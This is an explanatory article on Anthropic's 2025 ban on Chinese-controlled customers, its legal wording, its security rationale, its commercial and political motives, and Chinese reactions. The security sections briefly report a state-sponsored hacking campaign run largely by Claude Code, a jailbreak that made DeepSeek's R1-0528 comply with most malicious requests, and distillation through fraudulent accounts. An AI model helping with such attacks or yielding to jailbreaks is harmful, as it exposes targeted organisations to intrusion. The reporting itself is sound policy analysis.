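# Anthropic's 2025 ban on Chinese-controlled customers and the reactions to it

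## What Anthropic changed in September 2025

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. Former executives of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021, and by September 2025 it was valued at $183 billion, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Its main product is Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that are trained on huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The strongest versions are frontier models, meaning they are among the most capable AI models of their time. People use Claude through a website and app, a coding tool called Claude Code, or an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model and receive answers.

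Whichever route they take, the model stays on computers that Anthropic or one of its cloud partners runs. Anthropic can choose its customers because it doesn't release Claude's parameters. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters and run it, so the developer has little say over who uses it.

On 4 September 2025, Anthropic barred organisations from using its products if they are controlled from China or any other place where it does not allow those products, wherever the organisations operate. It announced the change in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), a five-paragraph notice that news agencies picked up the next day. Anthropic gave national security as its main reason. It also cited distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model so that it gains some of that model's abilities.

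This "ownership rule" is a term in Anthropic's contracts with its customers, not a US government regulation. In June 2026, the government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company responded by disabling both worldwide (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, 2026). That order applied to users based on their nationality, not on who controls the customer, and lasted a few weeks. The ownership rule is still in force.

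### Location rules before the change

Anthropic publishes a list of the countries and territories where people may use Claude, and any place not on it is an unsupported region. The list, *Where can I access Claude?*, does not include China (often called the People's Republic of China, or PRC, in official documents). Anthropic's consumer terms, in force from May 2025, already limited use of Claude to the supported places, as did the terms that Anthropic (2024) set for businesses using Claude through Google's cloud. RTÉ noted when it reported the change that companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran already could not buy Anthropic's commercial services.

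These rules were based only on location, so a Chinese group could get around them by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore, with local staff and a local bank account, and having it open an account with Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledged in its notice that companies from restricted regions were still getting access to its services, for instance "through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries". The Decoder, drawing on the Financial Times, pointed to Singapore subsidiaries in particular and listed ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the groups that the change could affect. Being covered by the rule doesn't establish that any of the three was a large customer.

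In June 2024, OpenAI tightened its own location rule, warning developers in China by email that from 9 July it would block API traffic from places it did not support. It still publishes a list of supported countries and warns that customers who use its API, or offer access to it, anywhere else may lose their accounts. The location rule alone excludes a request from Shanghai but not one from the Singapore office of a Shanghai company. OpenAI's newer measure covers middlemen, requiring approval for outside services that give their users direct access to its models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) dates this measure to 20 November 2026.

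In September 2025, Anthropic began restricting access based on a customer's ownership as well as its location. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer quoted by TRT World at the time, called this the first formal and public prohibition of its kind by a major US AI company.

### The text of the rule

The first of the two operative sentences bars companies or organisations, "regardless of where they operate", if their ownership structures "subject them to control" from places where Anthropic does not permit its products. Under the second, this "includes" any entity in which companies "headquartered in unsupported regions" hold, directly or indirectly, a stake of more than 50%.

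Customers over the 50% line are barred, and because the rule uses the word "includes", those under it can still be barred under the general test. Anthropic did not define control in the notice. Lawyers usually look at voting rights, board seats, vetoes and contracts that give one company power over another, but Anthropic mentioned none of these.

The word "headquartered" also matters, and Anthropic may have chosen it deliberately. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all have parent companies incorporated in the Cayman Islands, a common arrangement for Chinese technology groups that raise money abroad. A test based on the owner's place of incorporation would have missed all three, but a test based on headquarters covers them because they are based in Hangzhou, Shenzhen and Beijing respectively. The headquarters test also makes these groups' own shareholders irrelevant. Even if American funds own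 a large part of a company based in Beijing, its Singapore subsidiary is still majority-owned by a company headquartered in an unsupported region.

The change took effect immediately, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, an update normally binds customers 30 days after Anthropic posts it, but the company can suspend a customer without waiting if it reasonably believes they are breaking the regional policy.

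China was the country Anthropic named, but the rule applies equally to owners in Russia, Iran and North Korea. Sputnik's *美国公司禁止俄中等国公司使用Claude* (2026), a Russian state outlet's report on the policy as of November 2026, adds Belarus, Syria, Cuba, Venezuela, Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen. Anthropic's list of supported countries does omit Afghanistan, Belarus and Cuba. OpenAI's list includes Afghanistan, so each company uses its own judgement about which countries to support rather than a common legal category.

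Many businesses rent Claude through a large cloud provider instead of signing up with Anthropic directly. The Decoder reported that the ban covers these customers too, and Microsoft warns in its instructions for using Claude on its cloud that Anthropic's regional policy may apply. This closes an obvious way around the ban, but the cloud provider, rather than Anthropic, often holds the customer's account and presumably most of the available information about the customer.

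How Anthropic would find out who owns a customer is the largest gap in the text. The notice contains no procedure: no ownership declaration, no register to consult, no threshold above which a customer must supply documents. The commercial terms help a little. Customers must cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and their use of the services. But that duty supports compliance with the Usage Policy, the separate document on what people may do with Claude, and the clause does not mention shareholders. In practice the standard is whatever Anthropic reasonably believes. (It began checking users' identities in April 2026, but a passport does not show who owns the holder's employer.)

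### Four invented customers

Suppose a company in Shenzhen owns 60% of a software firm in Singapore. The rule bars the Singapore firm because its majority owner is headquartered in China, even if all its employees and customers are Singaporean.

If the Shenzhen company's stake were 45% instead, the firm would pass the numerical test, but whether it was barred would still depend on who held the other 55%. If a single Singaporean family held it all, the family could outvote the Shenzhen company, and it is hard to see how the firm would be under Chinese control. If the 55% were spread among hundreds of small investors who rarely vote, the Shenzhen company would probably pick the board, and the firm could well be barred under the general control test. Anthropic also wrote of ownership by "companies" in the plural, which suggests adding the Chinese stakes together. If a Beijing fund owned 10%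 of the firm, the combined Chinese stake would be 55%, and the firm would fail the numerical test.

Chains of owners are harder. Say the Shenzhen company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, and the holding company owns 60% of the customer. There are two ways to work out the "indirect" stake:

- Trace control link by link. Shenzhen has a majority of the holding company, which has a majority of the customer, so the rule bars the customer.
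- Multiply the shares. Shenzhen's economic interest in the customer is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, or 36%, and the customer passes. On this method the Shenzhen company would need about 71% at each of the two links to exceed half.

Anthropic did not say in the notice which method it uses, but the first fits the rule much better. Whoever controls the holding company's board decides how the holding company votes its 60%, so the Shenzhen owner can run the customer with a 36% economic interest just as well as with 100%. Even if the 50% test multiplied the stakes, the general control sentence would still cover the customer, so a company in this position would be unwise to rely on the 36% figure.

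The last case has no Chinese parent company. Two Chinese founders run an AI start-up headquartered in Singapore, and their outside investors are American and Japanese funds. The 50% test in the September notice does not cover this firm, because it counts only stakes held by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, not by individuals. Read literally, the test would not apply even if the founders owned 90% of the shares and lived in Beijing. The control test might apply if they lived in Beijing and held most of the votes, since control would then fairly plainly come from China. If they have moved to Singapore, the argument for Chinese control has to rest on their nationality or on family and business ties in China, and the notice has no test for either.

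### How US law counts to 50%

Anthropic's ownership rule resembled one that the US Treasury's sanctions office already used, which treats a company as blocked if sanctioned persons together own 50% or more of it. The Treasury rule also covers indirect ownership. If a sanctioned person owns half of one company, and that company owns half of a second, both are blocked. The Commerce Department adopted a similar test in late September 2025, about three weeks after Anthropic's notice. Its affiliates rule extended export controls (government limits on selling goods or technology abroad, here mainly advanced AI chips and the machines that make them) from companies on certain government lists to firms at least 50% owned by those companies. Commerce then suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. The rule was due to return on 10 November 2026 unless the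 department extended the suspension.

The US tests apply from 50% ownership and Anthropic's applies only above 50%, so a joint venture split exactly 50–50 with a Chinese company on a US list is restricted under the US tests but not under Anthropic's. More importantly, the US tests apply only when an owner is on a US list, while Anthropic's rule has no such requirement. For example, Anthropic's rule bars a Singapore subsidiary wholly owned by a Shenzhen toy maker that no US agency has ever listed, but neither US test covers it. The Commercial Terms deal with US sanctions and export law in a separate clause, so the ownership rule adds to the legal restrictions.

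### The wording now in force

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced on 8 October that a revised Usage Policy would take effect on 12 November, and the company clarified its regional policy at the same time. Russian media reported a new ban. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) described majority control as the key change, but noted that Anthropic called the text a clarification of existing rules. Anthropic's description is accurate, since Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) found the November version of the Supported Regions Policy identical to the one dated 12 May 2026.

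According to Meduza, the policy now excludes people who are physically in an unsupported region, as well as companies registered there and their employees, even those who work in a supported country. It also excludes any company, wherever it is based, if "people or organizations" from those regions have a controlling stake in it, even an indirect one. Kommersant says the policy covers Claude.ai, Claude Code, the API and the models that cloud platforms and resellers supply.

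As written, the clause on employees has the odd effect of barring a French engineer in the Paris office of a company registered in Beijing from using Claude, but not a Chinese engineer who works for a French company nearby.

The September notice counted only companies towards its 50%, while the current policy counts "people or organizations". Among the invented customers, the rule therefore now covers the Singapore start-up if Chinese founders living in Beijing hold a controlling stake. It is unclear whether the rule applies if those founders have settled in Singapore, because a person can be "from" China by nationality or by residence. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes the rule as covering overseas companies "controlled from those areas", which suggests residence. The founders' status does not matter if the American and Japanese funds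 hold the controlling stake.

Kommersant and Meduza don't settle whether the policy covers a subsidiary that is 45% Chinese-owned. Kommersant takes the policy to mean majority control, which would exclude the subsidiary from the ban. Meduza's summary uses the phrase "controlling stake", which in ordinary business usage can mean any holding large enough to decide the vote, as a 45% holding often is.

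## The case for the ban as a security and safety measure

Anthropic looks at who owns a customer because it believes the owner's government can put pressure on the customer anywhere in the world. It gave its reasons briefly in the September 2025 notice and at more length in Senate testimony that December and a May 2026 paper. An executive told the Financial Times that the company was acting to close a loophole, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups*.

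### Chinese law and the foreign subsidiary

Anthropic argued that Chinese law can require companies under Chinese control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Such companies would find it hard to refuse, even if their offices are abroad and their staff do not want to help. If that is right, moving an account from Shanghai to Singapore does not reduce the risk, and a rule based only on location does not address it.

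The main law behind this claim is China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, cited in written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025). Under Article 7, "all organizations and citizens" must "provide support and assistance to and cooperate with the State intelligence work", and must keep secret what they know of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand that help. *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017) called this a shift from defence to offence. China's Counterespionage Law had mostly obliged people to stop foreign spying, whereas the new law obliges them to assist China's own intelligence gathering. The new law gives no explicit right to refuse, and it punishes anyone who "obstructs" intelligence work without defining the word, so a company cannot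 be sure that it can safely decline. The US government's counter-intelligence centre, the NCSC, also reads the law as creating "affirmative" duties to help.

Lawyers disagree about whether those duties apply to Chinese companies abroad. The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling found nothing in the text that confines Article 7 to Chinese territory, although China's Cyber Security Law does contain such a limit. According to its report, *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019), a Chinese authority could claim jurisdiction over a foreign subsidiary, call on the Chinese citizens who work there, or instruct the parent company, which can usually replace the subsidiary's board. The firm relied on an English translation and principles of international law, and did not offer an interpretation under Chinese law.

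Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, took the opposite position when Western governments were deciding whether to let it build their networks. It commissioned an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which concluded that the law does not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China. A Chinese vice-minister also said that Beijing asks its companies to obey local law abroad. In *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, Yang (2019) collected other lawyers' objections. One of them, Paul Haswell of Pinsent Masons in Hong Kong, called the question of whether the law applies abroad a "red herring", because a company that refuses the state will suffer for it regardless of the law. In *The Zhong Lun Declaration* (2019), the law professor Donald Clarke also rejected the firm's reasoning, but acknowledged that Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania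 largely supported Huawei's position.

Commentators disagree even about how to read the drafting history. An earlier draft listed "enterprises" among those who must help, while the final text lists only "organizations". Mannheimer Swartling took the change as a deliberate catch-all, but Tanner took it as a softening that might give companies little relief in practice. Jeremy Daum, who writes for the translation site China Law Translate, doubted in 2024 that Article 7 was ever meant to require active help with gathering information. He pointed out that the article has no enforcement mechanism of its own, but accepted that a direct request from the security services would still be hard to resist.

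That concession matters more for Anthropic's argument than the dispute over wording. In *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for Sweden's national China centre, Carlsson (2025) concluded that the law can cover foreign subsidiaries but mostly confirms what already happened. On this account, companies would find it hard to refuse even without Article 7, because the party-state is powerful and the courts are weak. Yang found no public example of a company refusing such a request, other than by leaving China entirely. Other governments also demand data held abroad, but Microsoft fought one such US demand in court and won on appeal, before Congress changed the law. A Chinese law firm partner told Yang that no comparable route exists in China. Anthropic's argument therefore doesn't require the law to apply abroad, only that a Chinese parent company could be unable to refuse and that it controls its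 subsidiary.

The US Supreme Court accepted a similar premise in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), when it upheld a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or stop operating it in the US. The Court had no proof that China had ever used ByteDance to obtain American users' data, but it held that Congress could reasonably infer that China might. Anthropic's ownership rule could also affect ByteDance. However, the justices were deferring to Congress on national security, and they stressed that their holding was narrow.

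The TikTok case also differs from Anthropic's in the data the company holds. TikTok had data on 170 million Americans, while a Claude customer could give Beijing only its own prompts, Claude's answers and whatever its users typed in. Beijing might well want some of that, but the larger worry is that it could order the customer to use its Claude account for something else.

Majority ownership is a good proxy for a parent company's power to give orders to its subsidiary, but a poor one for pressure on individuals. According to Mannheimer Swartling, Article 7 could cover a Chinese citizen who works in Paris for a company with no Chinese shareholders. Carlsson adds that family or property in China can also expose people who are not Chinese citizens. Anthropic could close this gap only by screening people for nationality or family ties, which would exclude far more harmless users. The law also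 covers a German manufacturer's Shanghai office, but the older location rule already applies to that office.

No prominent independent expert appears to have endorsed the ban itself, but its premises have outside support from the Supreme Court, the NCSC and the US research organisation CNA. CNA concluded that companies must assist with state-directed intelligence efforts.

### Military and intelligence use

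Anthropic also argues that a Chinese-controlled subsidiary could use Claude to build products that end up with the army or the intelligence services. The argument depends on civilian technology reaching the military, and there is good evidence that it does. Chhabra pointed to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which channels commercial AI into military and intelligence work. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that a wide array of companies were helping the Chinese army adopt advanced technology for uses ranging from designing underwater drones to making decisions in combat. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), its May paper on competition with China, states that the army already uses models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

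The DeepSeek example shows that the army wants commercial AI, but also that it can get some without an American supplier. The ban can therefore deny it only the advantage Claude has over the best Chinese model, which matters most for tasks where a slightly weaker model fails. Hacking may be one of them. Chhabra told the Senate that in September 2025 Anthropic had disrupted a Chinese state-sponsored campaign that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. The tool carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, and the attackers stepped in only at the main decision points.

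That campaign is probably the best evidence that Claude can be useful to Chinese intelligence, but it is much weaker evidence for the ownership rule, because state hackers do not need to open an account in the name of a Tencent subsidiary. Anthropic stopped this group by detecting its activity. A contractual rule works best on companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect, and many of those companies would have used Claude only to write ordinary software.

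In Chhabra's testimony, Anthropic "laments" that "well-intentioned Chinese entrepreneurs and consumers" lose access, and blames the Chinese Communist Party for it. The company would presumably say that good intentions are irrelevant, since its concern is what a company could be forced to do later. Once a subsidiary has built a useful tool, Anthropic cannot trace it to its final user. This is a coherent reason for caution, but it also means that a Chinese-controlled company can clear itself only by finding a new owner. Anthropic's notice did not name any subsidiary that had passed Claude's abilities to the army, so outsiders cannot judge how often such transfers happen.

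### Distillation and the American lead

Chhabra said distillation lets Chinese labs make up for their shortage of computing power and stay close behind the American companies. If that is right, every large account a rival controls could supply it with training data. Barring the rival's subsidiaries removes the easiest source, because a legitimate business customer can send many requests without looking suspicious.

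It does not remove the others. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Chinese labs create thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around its controls, and an ownership rule will not stop a lab willing to do that. The rule can make distillation slower and more expensive, and it means Anthropic doesn't have to work out which of a Chinese group's subsidiaries is buying answers for its research lab. Anthropic has not published an estimate of how much this widens the lead.

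Chhabra also said that American models should not help Chinese platforms win customers around the world. This concern is about market share and relates less directly to security. Anthropic reasons that whoever supplies the world's AI will shape its rules, as it fears Huawei might have done with telecoms networks. But the Chinese platforms compete with American companies, so the policy Anthropic defends on security grounds also serves American commercial interests.

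### Why a lead might make AI safer

The September notice treats safety mainly as a matter of preventing misuse by authoritarian governments, and says little about the safety of AI itself. *2028*, published eight months later, makes the fuller argument and describes two possible futures. In one, the US and its allies are 12 to 24 months ahead of China in 2028. In the other, Chinese labs are almost level, because the US has failed to stop them from using smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation.

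Anthropic prefers the wide lead partly because it fears what the Chinese Communist Party would do with the best models. Repression has always needed large numbers of willing police and informers, and powerful AI could do much of their work. Its other reason is that a close race discourages caution. If two countries are level, companies have a reason to release their next models before finishing the safety tests, and governments have a reason not to impose rules that might slow their own labs. A country that is two years ahead can spend some of that time on testing without losing first place.

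A longer lead over Chinese labs also helps defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. According to Anthropic, the makers of Firefox then fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If Chinese labs need another year or two to match such a model, companies have that long to fix their software before Chinese hackers can attack it with an equally capable one.

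Anthropic also argues that the safety practices of whoever leads in AI matter. It wrote that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. A US government testing centre found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American reference models. Many Chinese models are also open-weight, so users can remove their safeguards. These are good reasons to worry about Chinese models, but a lab set back by two years can still release a dangerous model two years later.

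One objection is that American companies would keep racing each other. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all near the frontier, and a lead over China doesn't give any of them a lead over the other two. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offered a partial answer in early 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He could imagine democracies passing laws to restrain their own companies, but found it hard to imagine the US and China slowing down significantly for each other's sake. So the lead makes AI safer only if somebody uses it, most likely by passing such laws, and the ownership rule does not make that happen.

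Anthropic's position on diplomacy has a similar gap. The company supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, and expects them to go best when the US is far ahead and has something to bargain with. A large lead may give the US more leverage, but it also gives the Chinese government good reason to suspect that any proposal to slow down is meant to keep it behind. Amodei was already cautious about such talks in 2025, and expected at most a narrow agreement on the risk of AI systems acting on their own against human interests.

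### Would chip controls be enough?

Anthropic's testimony and its May paper both gave chips the most weight. Chhabra called access to advanced chips and the tools that make them "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. Months before the ban, Amodei had told the Council on Foreign Relations that export controls were the most important policy for US national security in any field. If that is right, most of the 12-to-24-month lead would have to come from the US government, and one company's sales rule would add little.

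Chhabra wants both, calling controls on physical chips "necessary but insufficient". A Chinese group that cannot buy the chips can rent computing power abroad, or use a foreign subsidiary to buy answers from a model someone else has trained. The ownership rule covers the second route. How much it adds depends on how well the chip controls work. Distillation also takes computing power, and Anthropic wrote that tighter controls could "materially impair" it by leaving Chinese labs with too little. The ban is therefore most useful while chips are still reaching China despite the controls, as they clearly were in 2026. Federal prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China.

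A bigger weakness is that Anthropic acted alone. In September 2025, a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore that lost Claude could still turn to OpenAI, which restricted access only by location. Chhabra knew this, and asked Congress and the administration to consider restricting access across the industry. The ban could do little for the American lead unless other companies copied it or Congress required them to. Anthropic has some reason to hope they will copy it. Amodei says that when it published the first "responsible scaling policy", a set of safety commitments that tighten as models become more capable, the other companies followed within months.

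### What the lost revenue says about motive

The ban cost Anthropic money. An executive told the Financial Times that it would affect revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", as RTÉ reported, and Amodei later said "several hundred million". Anthropic's annualised revenue (monthly sales multiplied by twelve) was about $5 billion in August 2025, so a loss of $200 million to $500 million would be 4% to 10% of that. These percentages are only a rough guide because the executive's figure had no stated time period.

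The ban is better evidence of conviction than Anthropic's lobbying for chip controls, because it meant giving up 4% of sales, while the lobbying lost it no customers. The ban also fits a longer record. Amodei had backed export controls for several years, and he says that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by about six months over safety concerns, just before ChatGPT came out, with "real commercial consequences". This is Amodei's own account, but a company indifferent to safety would avoid that kind of delay.

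Anthropic could easily afford the loss, however. It had announced a $13 billion funding round that week, about 65 times a loss of $200 million, and its number of large accounts had grown nearly sevenfold in a year. The lawyer Nicholas Cook expected the immediate commercial effect to be modest, since many Chinese groups were already choosing Chinese models. If Anthropic was short of computing power, it could have sold some of the freed capacity to other customers, making the net loss smaller than the executive's figure.

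The cost of the ban rules out the cynical explanation that Anthropic was simply trying to sell more Claude that quarter. But a company would accept a small loss either out of sincere concern for security or as a long-term investment in keeping rivals away from its models or pleasing officials in Washington, so the cost doesn't show which motive Anthropic had. Chhabra told the Senate that Anthropic had put national security ahead of its "near-term profit interest", which leaves open what it expected to gain later.

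## The case that the ban was political and commercial positioning

Sceptics can point to the announcement itself. After warning about spying and military use, Anthropic added that Chinese-controlled companies could use Claude to "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the US and allied countries. It ended by calling on AI companies to make sure the technology serves "US and allied strategic interests".

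Neither phrase describes a safety risk. If a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore uses Claude to write better accounting software and takes customers from an American firm, the only harm is the American firm's lost sales. Anthropic still gave such competition as a reason for the ban, and it presumably counts itself among the "trusted" companies. In the same short notice, it called for faster energy projects on US soil to support larger AI models, which would help its own business. On this reading, the notice was partly a lobbying document, and the ban showed that the company was serious.

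Anthropic's defenders can point out that the company began with Chinese law and mentioned competition only at the end of the paragraph, in the same sentence as distillation. It also stated its strategic aims openly, and it regards a Chinese platform's success abroad as a security problem as well as a commercial one. The wording shows that competition was one of the reasons for the ban, but not whether Anthropic would have imposed it without that reason.

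### Would a commercial rule look like this?

Chinese critics have mostly made the commercial argument about Anthropic's China policy in general. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in Science and Technology Daily, a newspaper under China's science ministry, responded to the *2028* paper. It cited an analysis of what it costs to generate 50 million tokens (the fragments of text by which AI companies bill). Anthropic's models cost two to three times as much as OpenAI's and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's, according to the analysis. A company with such prices has good reason to fear cheaper rivals and to want Washington to hold them back.

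People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) is a Global Times report on an essay that Amodei published that September. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said in the report that Amodei wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American models to protect Anthropic's advantage over Chinese open-weight models. Liu Shaoshan, a Shenzhen researcher who once worked with Amodei, said an AI company gains policy influence and a higher valuation once people regard it as "strategic infrastructure". That would matter to Anthropic, which was preparing for a possible stock market listing. The Communist Party controls both outlets, but some Americans were also suspicious of the essay. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic.

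The ban fits this explanation less well than the lobbying does. Anthropic barred all Chinese-controlled companies, including toy makers and banks. If it had only wanted to hold back competitors, it could have barred just Chinese AI labs and large platforms. Many of the customers it turned away will buy from Alibaba or DeepSeek instead, so the ban sends revenue to the rivals it is supposed to weaken. Such a broad rule makes more sense if Anthropic believed that Beijing could put pressure on any of these companies. But it also makes sense politically, because a blanket ban is much easier to explain to a senator than a list of exceptions.

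### Citing the ban in Washington

Amodei used the ban this way a month later, in a statement Anthropic published in October 2025 answering unnamed critics close to the Trump administration. He said people were accusing the company of wanting to harm start-ups and of building politically biased models. He had also heard the argument that state AI laws, one of which Anthropic had supported in California, could give China the lead. He replied that the real danger was selling American chips to Chinese data centres, and that Anthropic was the only frontier AI company to restrict sales to PRC-controlled companies.

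The ban made it harder to portray Anthropic as soft on China. Anthropic also had business with the government. In the same statement, Amodei mentioned a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Pentagon from July 2025 and an offer of Claude to federal agencies for $1. In the Senate that December, Chhabra similarly praised several of the Trump administration's policies, faulted Biden's for moving too slowly, and cited the ban immediately after saying that AI companies must put America's national security first. But he also urged the Trump administration to resist pressure to sell more powerful chips to China.

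Amodei cited the ban again in February 2026, during a dispute with the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act to make it remove its safeguards. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) lists the ban among the ways Anthropic had defended America's lead in AI against the company's own short-term interest.

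Amodei described the barred customers as "firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party", some of which the Pentagon had designated as Chinese military companies. The rule bars companies because of their ownership, whether or not they have links to the party. His description made the barred customers sound more dangerous than the rule requires, in a statement meant to show that Anthropic was on the Pentagon's side.

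Both statements show how Anthropic used the ban, but they are weak evidence of why it adopted it. Companies often find new uses for old decisions, and in September 2025 nobody at Anthropic could have known about the Pentagon's ultimatum. It is still plausible that Anthropic wanted goodwill in Washington that month, because it had already signed the Pentagon agreement and had opposed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. A document from before the ban showing that executives discussed its political value would be much stronger evidence than anything Amodei said afterwards.

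Amodei's general answer to such suspicions was that AI should be a matter of "policy over politics". The Pentagon dispute gives that some support. Anthropic kept its two limits, and President Trump then barred it from federal contracts, according to *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. If Anthropic had wanted official favour above all, it would probably have given in. That doesn't rule out a smaller political motive for the ban, which had cost the company far less.

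### The official and press reaction in China

The Chinese government first responded on 5 September 2025, when an AFP reporter asked about the ban at the foreign ministry's daily briefing. The spokesman Guo Jiakun said he was "not familiar with the specifics". He added that China opposes politicising trade and technology or using them as weapons, which "does no one good". The ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 5, 2025*, shows that he opened his answer to a question about Mexican tariffs in the same way, so this was probably a stock reply. He did not address Anthropic's claim about Chinese law.

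The Chinese edition of the Global Times went further that week in Li (2025), *商业炒作!美国一AI模型扬言禁止中企使用*, where the telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang called the ban commercial hype. Xiang argued that AI depends on chips, data, storage, communications and devices as well as models, and that Anthropic was flattering itself if it thought Chinese companies relied on it.

Liang and Hu (2025), in *Anthropic's Ban Fails to Curb China's Booming AI Industry*, published in Science and Technology Daily on 13 September, thought Anthropic would lose money and practical experience in a huge market while Chinese companies moved to domestic models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. This is hard to reconcile with Xiang's view, since a publicity stunt is supposed to benefit the company. Liang and Hu left open whether Anthropic had acted on its own initiative or under political pressure, and warned American technology companies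 against becoming "pawns". They called Anthropic's accusation about military and intelligence use false, but offered no evidence against it and did not discuss the intelligence law.

Chinese commentators found a better argument after the Pentagon dispute. They asked why anyone should trust American AI more than Chinese AI if Washington can threaten to force a company to remove its safeguards. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* (2026) pointed out that this argument applies the usual American complaint about China's intelligence law to the US. Several commentators added that Anthropic had brought the trouble on itself, because a company that presents its product as vital to national security strengthens the government's claim to control it.

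The comparison is partly fair, because both governments can put pressure on AI companies and the American threats were serious. But Anthropic refused publicly and then sued, while no Chinese company is known to have refused Beijing's intelligence services and stayed in the country. The dispute therefore weakens any claim that only authoritarian governments coerce companies, but does little to weaken the narrower claim that a Chinese company would find it harder to resist.

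ChinaTalk also quoted a less hostile Chinese column, on the news site Guancha, that found Anthropic's behaviour consistent. According to the column, Amodei worries about powerful AI spreading without limits, whoever has it, so Anthropic could both accuse Chinese labs of distillation and refuse the US military unrestricted use of its models. This is a good defence of the company's general outlook but a weaker defence of the ban, which excludes customers based on where their owners are headquartered. A rule aimed only at dangerous capabilities would be based on what customers do with Claude.

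By August 2026 the criticism had become part of diplomacy. American and Chinese officials expected to hold talks on AI before Xi Jinping's visit to the US on 24 September. On 30 August, Yuyuan Tantian (2026), an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published a long attack on Anthropic. It contrasted Amodei's hopes for AI with what it described as the company's reputation for overreach and surveillance. It also recalled a warning from China's industry ministry that Claude Code could send users' location and identity data to remote servers without their consent.

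Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) covered a post from an account that, it reported, officials often use to signal their thinking. The post set conditions for substantive talks, including proof that American AI companies face the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. It also called for the two countries to agree on a line between real security threats and ordinary technological competition. The post was aimed at Anthropic and American policy as a whole, and Bloomberg mentioned the ban only as background. Still, Anthropic had put security threats and competition in the same paragraph of its 2025 notice, and had decided alone where the line between them should fall.

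### Yao Shunyu's resignation

The ban announcement also upset at least one Anthropic employee. Yao Shunyu, a theoretical physicist trained at Tsinghua and Stanford, joined the company in October 2024 and worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He resigned on 19 September 2025, 15 days after the announcement, and started at Google DeepMind 10 days later.

In *My infant year as an AI researcher* (2025), Yao attributed about 40% of his decision to Anthropic's "anti-china statements". He objected especially to a recent public announcement that called China an "adversarial nation". He did not name the document, but Anthropic had used almost the same phrase in the September notice. He believed most of his colleagues would also disagree with the label. The other 60% of his decision was "more complicated" and mostly involved internal information he could not share. He still recommended Anthropic to physicists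 who wanted to move into AI.

Yao did not mention the sales rule. Someone could think it reasonable to refuse service to ByteDance's subsidiaries and still resent hearing their country described as an enemy, so his departure is evidence about Anthropic's language and should not be counted as opposition to the ban. Anthropic could have avoided that language and barred the same customers by referring only to Chinese law and corporate control.

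Anthropic distinguished between the Chinese state and the people who work for Chinese companies, but that evidently did not satisfy Yao. If other Chinese researchers feel as he did, the wording does harm even by Anthropic's own standards, since Chhabra told the Senate that the US benefits enormously from foreign talent, including many Chinese nationals.

### Dogma or strategy?

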